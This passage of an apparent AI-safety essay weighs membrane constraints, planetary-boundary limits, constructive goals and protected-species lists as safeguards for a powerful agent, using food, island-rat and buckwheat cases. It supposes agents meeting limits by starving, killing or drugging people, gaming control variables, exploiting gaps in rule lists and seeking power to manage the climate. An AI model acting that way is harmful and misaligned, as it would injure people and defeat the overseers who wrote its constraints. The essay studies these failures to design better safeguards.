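Both kinds of constraint fail in **the food case**. According to *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems*, food systems cause about 30% of human greenhouse-gas emissions. Farming also accounts for the nitrogen and phosphorus readings and much of the lost forest. An agent whose only aim was to bring the nine readings back within their limits could improve most of them by cutting food production.

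The membrane constraint wouldn't stop it, since Dalrymple thinks destroying someone's food sources almost surely doesn't pierce a membrane. The agent needn't destroy anything, either. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagined an AI whose actions make food unaffordable as a distant consequence. So the fourth premise is true but insufficient. A limit can constrain an agent's results without restricting how it achieves them.

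The obvious fix is to set a minimum as well as a maximum. Kittel and colleagues' model does this, with a minimum for yearly economic output and a maximum for carbon. But a minimum for total output is a poor safeguard against hunger. If 100 million people received no food and everyone else ate as before, the world's average food supply would fall by only 1.2%. The minimum therefore has to apply to each person. Such a threshold constraint depends on telling individuals apart, which is easy with people but practically impossible with ecosystems.

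Membrane constraints are still useful here, because causing hunger is only one way to meet a limit by harming people. An agent could also cut emissions by killing people, sterilising them by force or drugging them so that they want less. The planetary boundaries permit all of this, while a membrane constraint forbids it without anyone having to list the methods in advance.

### Killing rats to save birds

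On **the island**, the remedy is to kill the rats. Sealers and whalers brought them to South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, where the rats ate the eggs and chicks of birds that nest on the ground or in burrows. Between 2011 and 2015, a conservation trust dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait from helicopters. The bait also killed some native ducks and skuas, but in 2018 the trust declared the island free of rats, and the South Georgia pipit, a songbird found nowhere else, was spreading again. In a 2016 worldwide review, Holly Jones and colleagues found that 251 eradications of invasive mammals had benefited 236 native species and harmed seven.

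The threat to the birds, like the threat to the buckwheat, didn't come through a shared stock or flow. The limit on extinctions permits the cull but gives the agent little reason to carry it out, because losing the pipit would hardly change the measured extinction rate. The membrane constraint forbids poisoning the rats, and it doesn't require the agent to save the birds, because the rats pierce the birds' membranes and the agent only allows it. An agent under both constraints would therefore let the birds die out.

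This conflict is harder than those AI-safety researchers usually discuss. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a critic of membrane rules points out that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. But if a rat counts as an aggressor, so does the skua, a native bird that eats other birds' chicks. And a rat can't consent, as a surgeon's patient can. Conservationists want to remove the rat because people brought it and the birds have no defence against it. Neither constraint includes this judgement about which animals belong on the island.

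The same conflict arises when people cull fish to clear a murky lake or fell a plantation to restore a forest, because a rule protecting every organism prevents them from repairing the ecosystem. The most workable answer is probably to never allow violations of people's membranes, and to protect those of animals and plants unless someone other than the agent grants an exception. The agent would have to look for gentler methods first, such as a fence. This answer ranks people above rats, which most people accept but no theory of membranes can justify.

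### Membranes plus a short list

Dalrymple's constructive goals are clean water, food and a hospitable atmosphere. Adding them to the ban on piercing membranes fully solves the food case. It would also help Lake Erie, because people drink from it, but an agent could meet the water goal by building better filters and leaving the lake green. The goals would not help the buckwheat, the natural forest or the island's birds, because people don't need any of them for food, water or air.

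For the aerosols, the result depends on the wording. If "hospitable" refers to temperature, the goal gives the agent a reason to start spraying. An agent that must maintain a hospitable atmosphere also has a mandate to manage the climate and will seek the power to do so, which an agent that must only avoid making the atmosphere worse doesn't need. Environmental conditions therefore seem safer as limits on the agent's actions than as goals, except for small tasks with a clear end.

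Replacing "hospitable atmosphere" with the planetary boundaries would fix the wording, so an agent could no longer present cooling as a solution to high carbon dioxide. It would not solve the three local cases, because each involves the loss of something that is counted as replaceable in a global total.

### Naming the species and the site

A third kind of rule lists particular things the agent must leave alone, such as a certain plant, a certain marsh or the pipits on one island. It can protect the marsh without anyone having to show that the marsh has a membrane controlling what crosses its edge. Because the rule protects each entry separately instead of limiting a total, an agent can't make up for destroying one entry by improving another.

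The US Endangered Species Act works largely this way, and the buckwheat case shows how the wording of a rule can change the outcome. The plant's critical habitat is a 910-acre area marked on a map. According to the Fish and Wildlife Service, its purpose is to help people plan projects that avoid destroying habitat "while supporting current and future land-use plans". The designation doesn't create a reserve, so the government could approve a mine that would disturb 21% of the area once it had judged that Ioneer's measures to protect the plant were good enough. An AI with the rule "disturb none of these 910 acres" would have refused, but one told to avoid undue degradation would have had to make the same judgement as the government and might also have approved the mine.

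Lists also omit some species and add others late. Ioneer's permitting process began in early 2020, almost three years before the buckwheat was listed. Species that nobody has described can't be listed. And a list protects a site only from people who act there. The Fish and Wildlife Service names climate change and invasive plants among the threats to the buckwheat, and a ban on digging won't stop either. The plant needs both a rule about its 910 acres and a limit on the world's carbon dioxide.

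Naming species and sites helps most in two of the six cases, the plant and the natural forest. In the island case, naming the birds as what to protect gives whoever grants exceptions a reason to allow the cull.

### How long the list can grow

Critics can object that these additions undo the original idea of avoiding a list of everything people value. The design now has strict membranes for people and weaker ones for other organisms, nine or more limits with shares, a minimum amount of food for each person, and a register of species and sites. Each addition handles a case that somebody thought of, and there will be other cases.

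The critic in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expects this to go on forever, believing that "any finitely-specified deontology wouldn't ensure existential safety". A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* adds that patching every hole people can find is probably worthless against a cleverer AI that is trying to do harm, because it will find holes that people can't. Gaming of control variables by an agent is a milder version of the same problem.

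Dalrymple gives the best reply, which is that the list has to exclude disasters rather than describe a good world. His plan, as *Safety First* quotes it, adds perhaps "a handful of bounded constructive tasks like supplying clean water". A commenter on that post compares the task to running a zoo, and says a manual on how not to kill an orangutan might fill a few hundred pages, while books on how to make people happy fill about half a library.

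Mistakes in the two approaches also differ in how much harm they can do. People may lose a marsh that a list of prohibitions omits, but an agent that maximises a statement of human values meant to be complete may sacrifice anything the statement omits, everywhere. People can also check and correct a list one entry at a time, and environmental law has already produced many of the entries.

The reply is convincing for the food case and the worst climate risks. It is much weaker for the buckwheat, whose extinction would be a loss but not a catastrophe. Someone who wants only to prevent catastrophes can leave the plant off the list and rely on existing law, provided the AI has to obey that law. Protecting ecosystems for their own sake requires the longer list, and choosing its entries means deciding what is worth keeping.

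Neither list protects much against an agent that gains by finding gaps in it, so the word "bounded" in Dalrymple's plan may matter as much as the prohibitions. An AI that has to buy enough fertiliser for this year's maize on a thousand farms can finish the job and stop, while one that has to raise those farms' profits as far as it can will always have a reason to look for another gap.
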